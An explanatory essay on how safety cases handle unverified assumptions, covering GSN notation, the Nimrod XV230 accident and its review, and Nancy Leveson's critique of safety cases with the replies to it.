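# Unverified Assumptions in Safety Arguments: The Critique, the Remedies and Frontier AI Safety Cases

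## How a safety argument states what it takes for granted

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railway signalling, military aircraft and medical devices, and developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write similar arguments. In some industries the law requires one. An oil company in Australian waters may not build or operate an offshore facility without a safety case in force for that stage. A British gas transporter may not transport gas until the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, has accepted its safety case. The broader term "assurance case" covers arguments of this kind about any property, such as security or availability.

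Every safety case relies on some statements it doesn't prove. If one of them is false, the conclusion may not hold, however good the rest of the evidence is. Critics say the usual ways of writing safety cases make these statements too easy to overlook.

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is material, such as a test report, that the author offers in support of a claim. A premise, used broadly here, is any statement whose falsity would weaken or break the argument, wherever it appears. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), uses the textbook syllogism to separate good logic from true premises: all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. If "Socrates" is actually a cat named after the philosopher, the logic is still valid, but the argument is unsound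 because the second premise is false. Most safety arguments are inductive, so even true premises make the conclusion only probable.

### The notations

Many authors draw the argument as a diagram. The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, and its users agreed a common definition in Origin Consulting (York)'s *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011). The SCSC now maintains the standard and issued version 3 in May 2021, adding among other things a way to attach separate arguments about confidence. GSN has six core elements:

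- A goal, a rectangle, states a claim.
- A strategy, a parallelogram, describes the reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it. A reader should be able to delete every strategy without losing a step of the logic.
- A solution, a circle, refers to an item of evidence.
- A context element presents "a contextual artefact", which can be a reference to information kept elsewhere or a statement.
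- An assumption, an oval marked A, presents "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement".
- A justification, an oval marked J, presents "a statement of rationale", meaning the author's reason for finding a claim or a strategy acceptable.

An arrow with a solid head means that the lower element supports the upper one, while an arrow with a hollow head attaches context, an assumption or a justification to a goal or strategy. An author who draws two goals beneath a third asserts that the truth of the lower two is enough to establish the third, but the reader must judge whether it is.

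The other common notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), comes from the British firm Adelard. Its diagrams consist of claims, the arguments that link them and the evidence at the bottom. CAE has no separate context element, so definitions and conditions must go in the claims or the surrounding text. Neither notation is generally compulsory. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, for instance, allows GSN or claim trees in any safety case and warns against treating other formats as inferior.

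### The control-system example

The first GSN standard contains a small fictional argument whose top goal is "Control System is acceptably safe to operate". That goal has two branches below it, one about hazards and one about software.

The hazard branch starts from the goal that all identified hazards "have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated". A context element points to the list of hazards, which comes from a functional hazard analysis, a study of what could go wrong if each function of the system failed. The strategy is to address each identified hazard separately. The three resulting goals are that hazard H1 no longer exists, that H2 has a probability below 10⁻⁶ per year, and that H3 has one below 10⁻³ per year. Formal verification (a mathematical check of the design) and fault tree analysis (a calculation of how component failures combine) supply the evidence.

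All of this shows only that the *identified* hazards are under control. The top goal is about the whole system, including any hazards that were missed, so it follows only if the list of hazards is complete. Assumption A1 is that "All hazards have been identified", and no argument or evidence supports it.

Suppose the analysts missed a hazard, H4, with a probability of 0.02 per year. Every goal in the hazard branch is still true, because each covers only identified hazards. The verification and the fault tree are also correct. Adding up the listed hazards gives a chance of at most about 0.001 that any of them occurs in a given year, but the real chance of a hazard occurring is around 0.02, some twenty times higher. If H4 is serious enough to need the same limit as H2, its probability is 20,000 times that limit. Nothing in the lower part of the diagram would change, and more testing of H1,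 H2 and H3 would not reveal the error.

The same omission could also weaken the software branch. Its goal is that developers built the software to a safety integrity level (SIL) appropriate to the hazards. SILs run from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. In the example, the primary protection system has SIL 4 and the secondary one has SIL 2. If H4 depends on the secondary system, SIL 2 may be too low. The statement covering this point, "SIL apportionment is correct and complete", is presented as a justification, but it reads as a claim of fact and gives no rationale.

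Origin Consulting (York) invites readers to query this allocation of SILs and suggests that the discussion could lead to a demand for a proper justification, but the commentary raises no such query about A1. The commentary also warns that using GSN does not make an argument true. The example is meant to teach notation, so it would be unfair to read it as a model of good safety engineering, but it shows how much of an argument can depend on a single unsupported assumption.

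### How context spreads

An assumption like A1 applies to everything beneath the element it is attached to, so an author writes it only once. Under the SCSC's rules, context works the same way, and nothing lower down should contradict it. Justifications apply only to the element they are attached to. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) even stated that an assumption's scope "is the entire argument", a sentence that version 3 leaves out.

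In the control-system example, a context element called "Operating Role and Context" is attached to the top goal. The probability given for H3, several boxes down, therefore holds only for that operating role, though the box for H3 does not mention it. Inheritance keeps diagrams short, but it can place a condition far from the claims that depend on it, and an engineer who changes the operating role has to recheck every claim below the top goal.

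A word's meaning can also change between levels of an argument. The SCSC gives the example of "software", which may mean all the software at the top of an argument and only the application software a few levels down. The argument then no longer covers the operating system, and the higher claim loses part of its support even though no box looks wrong. Tools can check a diagram's structure automatically, but finding this kind of gap takes an attentive reader.

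### Scope limits and factual premises

One use of context in a safety argument is to limit the scope of a claim. In the running example in the SCSC's guidance, the top goal is that an industrial press is acceptably safe to operate within one named plant. Naming the plant defines which question the argument addresses. Such a limit cannot be false, but it can make the claim too narrow to be useful, as in the SCSC's mock claim that "The system is safe on Tuesdays".

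"The press will only ever operate in that plant" is, by contrast, a factual premise about what owners and operators will do, and it can turn out wrong. Supporting it would take a different kind of evidence from what the design documents provide, such as a fixed installation, terms in the sale contract or a programme of inspections.

Scope limits and factual premises are easy to confuse because the same words can state either. Fault tree analyses, for example, often specify operating hours per year. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of H3 at 0.0008 per year for a system that runs 2,000 hours, which meets the target of 0.001. The 2,000 hours is a scope limit as long as the result is used only to describe a system that runs for that long. It becomes a factual premise when somebody relies on the result to approve the real plant. If the operator then runs the system for 8,000 hours, the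 probability rises to roughly 0.0032 and misses the target, though the analyst made no mistake.

This happens with every scope limit in a case that supports a decision. The decision concerns actual use, so somebody has to assume that actual use will stay inside the limit. The author can legitimately leave the operator or the regulator to assume this, provided they know they are assuming it.

### Four ways in which a premise can be weak

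A premise may be hidden inside context or a definition. In an example from the SCSC, a goal claims a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per year, and a context element beside it reads "System has no common mode failures". A common-mode failure disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Suppose a system has two redundant channels that each fail with probability 10⁻³ in a year. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 10⁻⁶. If one channel failure in a hundred also disables the other channel, the chance is at least 10⁻⁵, ten times higher. The numerical claim therefore depends almost wholly on a sentence that looks like background. The SCSC advises moving that sentence into an assumption, although what a context element may properly assert is disputed.

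A less obvious assumption may be contained in a single word. In the press example, a context element reads "All applicable safety standards & regulations", and three goals follow, one for each rule on the list. The word "all" implies that no fourth rule applies. Definitions can also contain assumptions. An argument over all "credible" hazards depends on someone's judgment of which hazards are credible, and any hazard judged not credible is left out of the diagram.

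A premise may instead be stated without support, as A1 is. This is better than hiding it, because a reviewer can find the oval and ask what supports the premise. But moving the claim about common-mode failures from context to assumption adds no support for it.

A premise may also be supported by weak evidence. Suppose the author turns A1 into a goal and cites the hazard analysis report beneath it. The report may describe an earlier version of the system, or its authors may have lacked the relevant experience. Two reports that seem to confirm each other may both start from the same flawed model. In all these cases the diagram looks complete, and reviewers can find the fault only by reading the documents. The SCSC therefore asks them to do so, which includes reading the hazard log when the argument claims that all the hazards in it are closed.

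Finally, an argument can depend on premises that nobody thought of. In an example from the SCSC, a vehicle is travelling at 80 mph, and the argument concludes that the driver is breaking the speed limit. The road turns out to be private. The conclusion holds only if the road is public, but no one had written that down, so there was no box to inspect. The SCSC says the search for such facts is open-ended and takes extensive knowledge of the domain.

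One error can involve more than one of these weaknesses. In the control-system example, the sentence "All hazards have been identified" is stated but unsupported, and nobody thought of H4. The oval gives a reviewer a reason to look for a fourth hazard but doesn't indicate where.

### Where an argument may stop

Even a good safety case makes assumptions, because every argument has to stop somewhere. *Presumptions, Assumptions, and Presuppositions of Ordinary Arguments* (Plumer, 2016) offers a test for finding the unstated ones, which is to treat the argument as fully cogent without the candidate statement and ask whether the candidate must then be true. "All hazards have been identified" passes this test, because an argument can properly move from the identified hazards to the safety of the system only if no hazard has been missed.

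Applied without limits, however, the test identifies endless statements, including trivial ones such as "there is at least one justified inference". Plumer excludes these because they belong to reasoning in general and not to any particular argument. Rules of inference must also be excluded, for a reason Lewis Carroll gave in 1895. Someone who concludes B from "A" and "if A, then B" is using a rule. If that rule is added as a third premise, another rule is needed to apply the three premises together, and so on without end. An author who tried to state and support everything would never reach the conclusion. The SCSC gives reviewers similar practical advice, telling them not to chase "an unattainable deductive argument".

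So the disagreement is about which statements may stand unsupported, and who decides. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises in its guidance that an assertion made without evidence should be self-evidently true to practitioners in the field. The name of a building contractor, which appears as context in one of the GSN examples, would easily meet this criterion. "All hazards have been identified" seems unlikely to, because practitioners know that finding hazards is skilled work that sometimes goes wrong.

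The SCSC's own diagrams treat similar claims differently, so they do not settle the matter. One example in version 3 shows "All relevant hazards are identified" as a goal, which the author must support. A template for software arguments in the same document makes nearly the same statement an assumption. The difference may be justified, because a software team may well receive its list of hazards from the engineers responsible for the whole system. The team can fairly assume the list is complete if those engineers argue for its completeness in their own part of the case, and a reviewer can check whether they did.

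The author first decides whether to record a statement as an assumption. GSN defines an assumption by the author's intention to leave the statement unsupported, and sets no limit on how important the statement can be. The reader can reject the author's choice but has to notice it first, and is usually a regulator or customer who knows the system less well than the author does.

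## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that assumed safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod maritime reconnaissance aircraft, serial number XV230, caught fire shortly after refuelling from a tanker over southern Afghanistan. It exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) had completed the year before.

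The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. That judgment has the benefit of hindsight, but the safety case's errors were specific, and people who knew the aircraft could have caught several of them at the time.

### The fire

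In the Review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the ignition source was the cross-feed duct, a hot-air pipe running through the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment low in the fuselage. The fuel most probably overflowed from a tank during refuelling, escaped through a blow-off valve just forward of the bay, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and got in through joints and seals. The second most likely source of the fuel was a leak from a fuel coupling, a joint between two pipes.

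If the fuel did overflow, no part of the aircraft had to break for the accident to happen. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the MOD set up after the Review, says in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that the duct and the valve both operated as designed. The danger came from their positions, and it had built up in stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. An analyst who only asked which components might fail could have missed the danger.

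### Who wrote, checked and accepted the case

Regulations from September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun in April 2001. It continued until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the MOD's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed support for the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a privatised defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

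BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" (still needing work) and 30% "Unclassified" (without a risk rating), with some hazards in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

The customer could have found this out from BAE Systems' reports, but the project team did not read them carefully. It had delegated the work to a relatively junior person and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the reports. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

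The people who flew and maintained the aircraft also had no chance to object. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped to write the case, and very few people there knew it existed. The Military Aviation Authority says the full case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

### The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced much of this carelessness to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those preparing the safety case therefore had little reason to search for hazards. They collected old design and compliance documents, and the safety case recorded what they already believed.

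Thirty years of service is some evidence of safety, and the safety case could reasonably have included it as a claim and tested it. The claim would not have held up well. If a type of accident has never happened in *n* flying hours, the usual 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n* per hour, so showing a rate below one in a million hours takes about three million hours without such an accident. A fleet of 40 aircraft would have to average nearly seven hours per aircraft every day for 30 years to reach that total.

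The calculation also assumes that the aircraft and its use stayed the same, but both changed. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old when the case was written. Operations in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq had increased the demands on the fleet, and the airframes were ageing. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave said the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

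The assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" differed from those in the control-system example because it was the very conclusion the safety case was supposed to establish. The people producing the case took it for granted, and this affected how carefully they examined everything else.

### Hazard H73

The safety case did include the hazard most relevant to the fire, H73, which concerned the cross-feed duct and the possibility of a catastrophic fire. BAE Systems had not assessed it properly and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". The project team then rated it "Tolerable".

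A risk rating of this kind combines severity with probability. An explosion in flight is about as severe as an outcome can be, so the rating could be tolerable only if the probability was low. George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable", Army Technology reported. He conceded that a higher grade would have been right and would have led to further action.

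The Military Aviation Authority lists the statements in the safety case that made a fire there look unlikely or controllable:

| What the authors wrote | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The zone had a fire detection and suppression system. | It had neither. |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start. | Crews routinely used it throughout flight, to supply the extra air-conditioning unit. |
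| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, was missing from some parts and was in poor condition in others. |
| In-service data made a fuel leak "improbable", at one coupling leak per million flying hours. | There were 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and about one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006. |

The error about the duct matters most. Aircraft refuel in the air long after their engines have started. If the duct had been used only at engine start, it would have been cool during refuelling and could not have ignited overflowing fuel, so anyone who believed that sentence had good reason to dismiss the risk of the accident that later happened.

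The leak figure was also badly wrong. One leak a fortnight is 26 a year. If the safety case's figure of one leak per million hours applied to each aircraft, 26 leaks would take 26 million flying hours, or roughly 3,000 aircraft flying nonstop for a year. If it applied to each coupling, the gap is smaller, because an aircraft has many couplings. The Military Aviation Authority judges the figure "far too optimistic" on either reading.

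Even with a correct leak rate, the safety case would have missed the risk of fuel overflowing through the blow-off valve just forward of the bay. Earlier Nimrod crews had seen the valve expel fuel during refuelling, and the service knew that such fuel could re-enter the fuselage further back.

### Would clearer notation have helped?

The false statement about the duct comes closest to a premise hidden in context, because it reads like a description of how the aircraft works, which an author could easily place in a GSN context element. Clearer notation might have helped. If the author had been required to present "the duct is in use only during engine start" as a claim with evidence, someone would have had to look for the evidence, and a flight engineer could have quickly corrected the claim. But hardly anyone at Kinloss knew there was a safety case, so a flight engineer there was unlikely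 to see the statement.

The assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" was harder to spot, because it guided the work without being a step in the argument. Writing it down would have exposed it to the objections above, but no notation can make people write down an assumption they don't notice they are making.

The claim about the fire suppression system is best treated as a premise stated without adequate support, because there could be no evidence for equipment that did not exist. Requiring every such claim to cite a drawing or an inspection record would probably have revealed the error, if somebody had read the document cited. The Military Aviation Authority notes that the false claim could also have discouraged further thought about fire, since it implied a second line of defence.

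The safety case's claims about the leak rate and the insulation had weak support. It cited in-service data for the leak rate, and a reviewer had to compare the figure with the maintenance records to find the fault. Checking the insulation claim required someone to look at the ducts on an actual aircraft. Nobody made either check, and redrawing the argument would not have fixed either failure.

The overflow contradicted a premise that the authors never thought of, namely that no fuel could enter the bay from outside. An explicit claim that the list of hazards was complete could have prompted someone to ask refuelling crews what they had seen. Because people in the RAF already had the relevant knowledge, this omission was much easier to avoid than the omission of a new hazard would have been.

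The unfinished hazards are the strongest evidence against the idea that notation would solve the problem. BAE Systems' reports clearly labelled H73 "Open" and "Unclassified", and the project team and QinetiQ accepted the work anyway. A one-page diagram showing two-fifths of the hazards as unfinished might have made the handover more awkward for BAE Systems, but the company would also have chosen which diagram to show.

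### What the criticised parties said

Haddon-Cave criticised ten people: three at BAE Systems, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two former heads of defence logistics. BAE Systems accepted "full responsibility" for its failings and apologised unreservedly, in a statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished as *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*. The company described them as failings in how it had applied its internal processes and procedures, a milder account than Haddon-Cave's finding that the company deliberately withheld the scale of the unfinished work.

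Baber told the inquest that placing fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw", which puts some of the blame on decisions made decades earlier. In an interview for the Review, Baber also described lacking supervision and feeling "abandoned" after the MOD removed a tier of senior officers from the chain of airworthiness responsibility.

Haddon-Cave partly agreed. Chapter 13 of the Review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes a logistics organisation that had to cut its costs by 20% over about five years while reorganising repeatedly and supporting two wars. In 1998, a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness had warned that shrinking resources threatened safe standards, and officials dismissed the warning as "emotive comment". Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the project team's failures but did not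 excuse them. They also suggest why nobody looked closely, since careful reading takes time and the organisation was rewarding people for saving money.

### The recommendations

Haddon-Cave did not recommend abolishing safety cases, and in the 2017 speech called them "invaluable" when properly used. The Review instead recommended that the MOD:

- keep the concept, but slim it down to a single concise case for each type of aircraft, backed by a single risk register;
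- rename safety cases "Risk Cases", to draw attention to managing risk rather than assuming safety;
- have the regulator and the armed services write and maintain them, without outsourcing them to industry;
- give front-line maintainers and operators a major role;
- make them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

The new name reflected advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety specialists at the University of York. They said no system is absolutely safe, so a case should argue that the risks are controlled and show where more work is needed. Haddon-Cave was also wary of GSN, and warned in the 2017 speech that a diagram with safety as its top goal can become a self-fulfilling prophecy and that complexity gives "false comfort". The GSN standard later gained a notation for recording challenges to an argument, partly in response to the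 Review.

Giving operators a major role looks like the strongest of these proposals, because it would have put the sentence about the duct, the leak figure and the history of the blow-off valve in front of people who knew better. The Nimrod evidence gives less support to bringing the work in-house, since an MOD team carried out the third phase and gave H73 its "Tolerable" rating.

The defence secretary accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations. The new name was one of the four he rejected, according to slides by Atherton (2014) on the Military Aviation Authority. The MAA External Audit Panel (2017) reported that external auditors were satisfied in 2014 that the MOD had implemented the recommendations as intended. Yet the Military Aviation Authority writes in its manual that safety cases are all too often just a store of evidence, with no coherent thread connecting it to the safety claim.

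Safety specialists still disagree about what the accident implies for safety cases in general. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites Haddon-Cave's finding that a proper safety case would have saved XV230 as evidence that safety cases are crucial when used effectively. Nancy Leveson, one of the best-known critics of safety cases, cites the same accident as evidence against them. Haddon-Cave's finding only partly supports the paper's view, because a thorough inspection of the dry bay could have found the same danger even without a safety case.

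## Nancy Leveson's objections and the replies to them

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, thinks regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument that it is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses "assurance case" as the general term and "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. So she accepts collecting evidence about safety but objects to collecting it to support a conclusion the author has already chosen.

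Two of Leveson's objections directly concern assumptions. She says that people arguing that a system is safe favour whatever supports that conclusion, and that the usual methods of analysis share a false premise about how accidents happen. She also says that safety cases come too late, that they turn into paperwork, and that some industries using them have had more accidents.

### Why arguing for safety favours convenient premises

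In slides from about 2011, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson wrote that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe", even when it isn't. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The author of a safety case sets out to show that the system is safe.
2. People notice and interpret evidence in ways that confirm the goal they have set themselves. Psychologists call this confirmation bias.
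3. Some evidence of safety exists for almost any system, including unsafe ones, so the author will find some.
4. A persuasive safety case is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe.
5. Engineers should instead look for ways in which the system could be unsafe.

Leveson's slides are about evidence, but the reasoning applies at least as well to premises, which are easier to produce. GSN allows an author with no evidence that a hazard list is complete to write "All hazards have been identified" in an oval. An honest author who expects the system to be safe may find the statement too obvious to need support, much as the people working on the Nimrod assumed it was "safe anyway".

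The evidence in step 4 is weaker the more often unsafe systems get persuasive safety cases. Suppose that 90% of the systems submitted to a regulator are safe, and that developers can write a persuasive case for 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones. A persuasive case then raises the probability of safety only from 90% to about 91%. If strict review cuts the 80% to 20%, the probability rises to nearly 98%. Leveson's "always" implies that developers can write a persuasive case for an unsafe system as often as for a safe one, which would make a persuasive case no evidence of safety. Her objection doesn't need so strong a claim, since even the 80% figure would make safety cases a poor basis for approval.

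Peter Wilkinson, a former British offshore regulator, reviewed Leveson's paper in December 2011 while advising the US Chemical Safety Board on its Deepwater Horizon investigation. In his review, which shares her paper's title, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, he accepts her point about confirmation bias and says it is why British and Australian offshore regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by a regulator. He thinks Leveson paid too little attention to the regulator's role. That seems fair, but he had helped develop the North Sea regime himself, and he gives no figures on how many bad safety cases regulators caught. The Nimrod's independent adviser also had a duty to challenge, but signed off without reading the reports.

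Leveson discussed review in February 2014, in a thread called *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* on a mailing list for system safety specialists. Leveson (2014) wrote that review will not help when the methods of analysis are inadequate. In another message, Leveson said that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the developer neither chooses what to give the regulator nor leaves out negative evidence.

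A required process removes some choices, such as which tests to report, but an engineer following a prescribed hazard analysis still has to judge which causes are credible and how probable they are. The Nimrod project team made this kind of judgment when it rated the risk of a fire "Tolerable".

Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked in the same thread why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on behalf of the US regulator don't suffer from confirmation bias "in spades". The question assumes that they don't. A good record in civil aviation could also support Leveson as easily as Ladkin, because regulators prescribe much of the certification process.

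Part of this dispute was about what "safety case" means. Leveson complained that many people in the thread were using the term for any evidence that involves safety. Ladkin replied with a list of differing official definitions and pointed out that English law specifies what an offshore or railway safety case must contain. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at York, then listed six concerns that seemed common to all the definitions. Rae singled out one as a scientific disagreement: whether an explicit safety argument increases confirmation bias and so makes good review harder.

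Researchers could test whether a safety argument affects how well reviewers find flaws. They could give two groups of reviewers the same evidence with the same planted flaw, add a safety argument for one group only, and count how many in each group find the flaw. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) did run an experiment because of concern about confirmation bias, but it tested whether the notation influences the structure of the argument.

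### Prescriptive rules make assumptions too

If regulators stopped relying on arguments, they would need an alternative, and detailed rules are the obvious candidate. Wilkinson points out that showing that a set of rules makes a system safe is as hard as showing this by argument. Anyone who approves a system because it follows the rules assumes that the rules cover its hazards. The people who wrote the rules made that assumption in advance for every system of the type, often before the system in question existed.

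The assumption is more reasonable when the systems are similar. Leveson's paper compares safety cases with how the US Navy manages its nuclear submarines. Wilkinson replies that one organisation runs a fleet with only a few classes of submarine, whereas many companies run offshore installations, and even platforms that look similar usually have their own design and equipment. Zotov's *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (2021) describes an "apparently sensible" regulation that proved counter-productive, partly because operators would have done better to concentrate the available water where it mattered.

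In practice, safety regimes tend to combine fixed rules with safety cases. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire, recommended both, and Wilkinson says Britain and Australia have both.

### The assumption that accidents come from failures

Leveson's other objection about assumptions applies even if every author is impartial. Fault tree analysis and similar techniques identify components that might fail and then combine the probabilities. They assume that accidents come from component failures, and therefore that a system of reliable parts must be safe. A safety argument that uses their results depends on the same assumption, usually without stating it.

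Leveson says in her slides that accidents involving software usually come from flawed requirements, often because someone made a wrong assumption about how the controlled system operates. The software can then meet its specification and still cause an accident. The same can happen with hardware. The Nimrod's hot-air duct and blow-off valve both operated as designed.

In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson quotes a typical aircraft requirement that the probability of all the wheels braking inadvertently during take-off after V1 must be below 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. V1 is the speed beyond which the crew should continue the take-off, because there may not be enough runway left to stop. By the usual 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this rate directly would take about 600 million flights without such an event, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components.

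Suppose that a computer applies the brakes whenever sensors report that the aircraft has touched down. On a bumpy runway, an aircraft near take-off speed bounces briefly into the air and comes down again. The sensors correctly report a touchdown, and the computer brakes, as its specification requires. Nothing has failed, so a fault tree built from component failures omits this event. If it happens once in 100,000 take-offs, the true rate is 2,000 times the limit, but the calculated rate doesn't change.

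Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst starts by drawing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. In the braking example, the crew controls the braking computer, the computer controls the brakes, and the sensors report back to the computer. For each command, the analyst then asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or continue it for the wrong length of time.

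For the brakes, one unsafe control action is "the computer commands braking during take-off after V1". The analyst turns this into a constraint, that the computer must never do so, and looks for ways the design could violate it. For example, the computer could treat a take-off as a landing. The analyst then asks how the computer tells the two apart, and so comes to consider the skip on the runway.

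The engineers might respond by blocking automatic braking whenever the engines are at take-off thrust. This adds the assumption that crews never land with the engines at that setting. Leveson wants engineers to record such assumptions and monitor them in operation through leading indicators, warning signs that appear before an accident. The airline could search its flight recordings for landings with thrust close to the blocking threshold. An increase in such landings would show that the assumption was weakening while the brakes were still working on every landing.

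This is a better way to treat an assumption than leaving it in an oval on a diagram, because somebody is responsible for checking whether it is still true. It could also fit easily into a safety case, with the constraint as a goal and the flight recordings as evidence for it. Leveson objects to certifying the aircraft on the basis of the resulting argument.

Her evidence for STPA includes a project in which MIT and Japan's space agency compared it with fault tree analysis on an unmanned cargo spacecraft. The slides list 16 kinds of cause, including component failures, delayed activation and incorrect feedback. STPA identified all of them, while the fault tree identified only some. In an assessment of a missile defence system, analysts found so many ways an inadvertent launch could happen that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was operating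 as intended.

These results support the claim that fault trees miss important causes. They are weaker evidence that STPA prevents more accidents, because a longer list of causes may include many that hardly matter, and the method's proponents helped run the comparison. Leveson's *Safety III* (2026) says that radiation therapy has begun to use modern safety engineering successfully. This is evidence that hospitals find it practical, but it doesn't show how the approach compares with safety cases.

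STPA also can't show that its search for hazards is complete, and Leveson doesn't claim that it can. Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020), a software engineer's notes on a talk she gave that July, records her view that hazard analysis can find problems but "cannot prove that no problems exist". She thinks engineers should aim for exploration rather than confirmation.

But a regulator who receives an STPA report still has to approve or refuse the system. Approving it means accepting that the search for hazards was good enough, which is close to the control-system example's assumption that all hazards have been identified. Patrick, a contributor to the 2014 thread, made the related point that for a failure to find hazards to count as evidence of safety, somebody has to argue that a proper search would have found them, which already sounds like the standard guidance for a safety case.

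Surfing Complexity describes a dispute between Leveson and specialists in resilience engineering, who study how people keep complex systems working. Leveson attributes accidents to hazards that the design failed to control, whereas resilience engineers think every design is incomplete and operators always have to make up for the gaps. If they are right, an STPA will also miss things, because an analyst who leaves a valve or an informal practice off the control diagram will ask no questions about it.

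### Late arguments and paperwork

In the summary of her July 2020 white paper on safety assurance and GSN, listed on *Nancy's White Papers*, Leveson objects to the effort people put into showing that a system is safe after they have designed it. The paper sets out alternatives. A flaw found after the design is finished is expensive to fix, so everyone involved has a reason to accept a small patch or a generous assumption.

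In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the premise that developers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. By 2000, researchers at York and Adelard, who developed the two main notations, were telling developers to build the safety case alongside the system. But Habli and colleagues find the charge of confirmation bias credible and worth considering.

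Their reply refutes the claim that safety cases are only ever produced late, but not the weaker claim that late safety cases are common. Hawkins himself, in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists after-the-fact assurance among the weaknesses of current practice. Starting early would not remove confirmation bias, but it would make it easier to act on evidence that a system is unsafe.

The complaint about paperwork appears in MIT's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, which describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. It gives the Nimrod as its example and says that the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. Leveson goes further in her slides, writing that the investigation placed "primary responsibility" on safety cases. This overstates Haddon-Cave's findings.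 He condemned the Nimrod's safety case and the people responsible for it, but recommended keeping safety cases in a shorter form.

Writing a safety argument can also be useful. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found "good support" for the view that Britain's safety case regulations improved the identification and control of hazards. Some organisations had never examined their operations so rigorously before preparing a safety case. Vectra found mixed views about the effect on safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits and disadvantages, so it is evidence of what people in the industry thought, not of how many accidents they avoided.

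### The claim about accident rates

Leveson wrote in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases and goal-based regulation have had "much higher accident rates", and she named offshore oil exploration and production. No other sentence in the paper drew as much attention. Wilkinson objects that she gives no source and that the published North Sea data do not support the claim.

He is right that the claim needs a source, but his data can't settle the matter. The series he cites begins in the late 1990s, and the safety case regime began in the early 1990s, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. He also accepts that major accidents are rare, that figures for minor injuries don't track them, and that it is hard to separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes.

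Zotov makes the opposite claim, that major accidents in the North Sea stopped after the regime came in. This is also weak evidence. A region that averages one major accident every ten years has about a 14% chance of going 20 years without one, even if nothing improves. The Piper Alpha fire also made companies and regulators determined to prevent another such disaster, which could have reduced accidents even without the safety case requirement.

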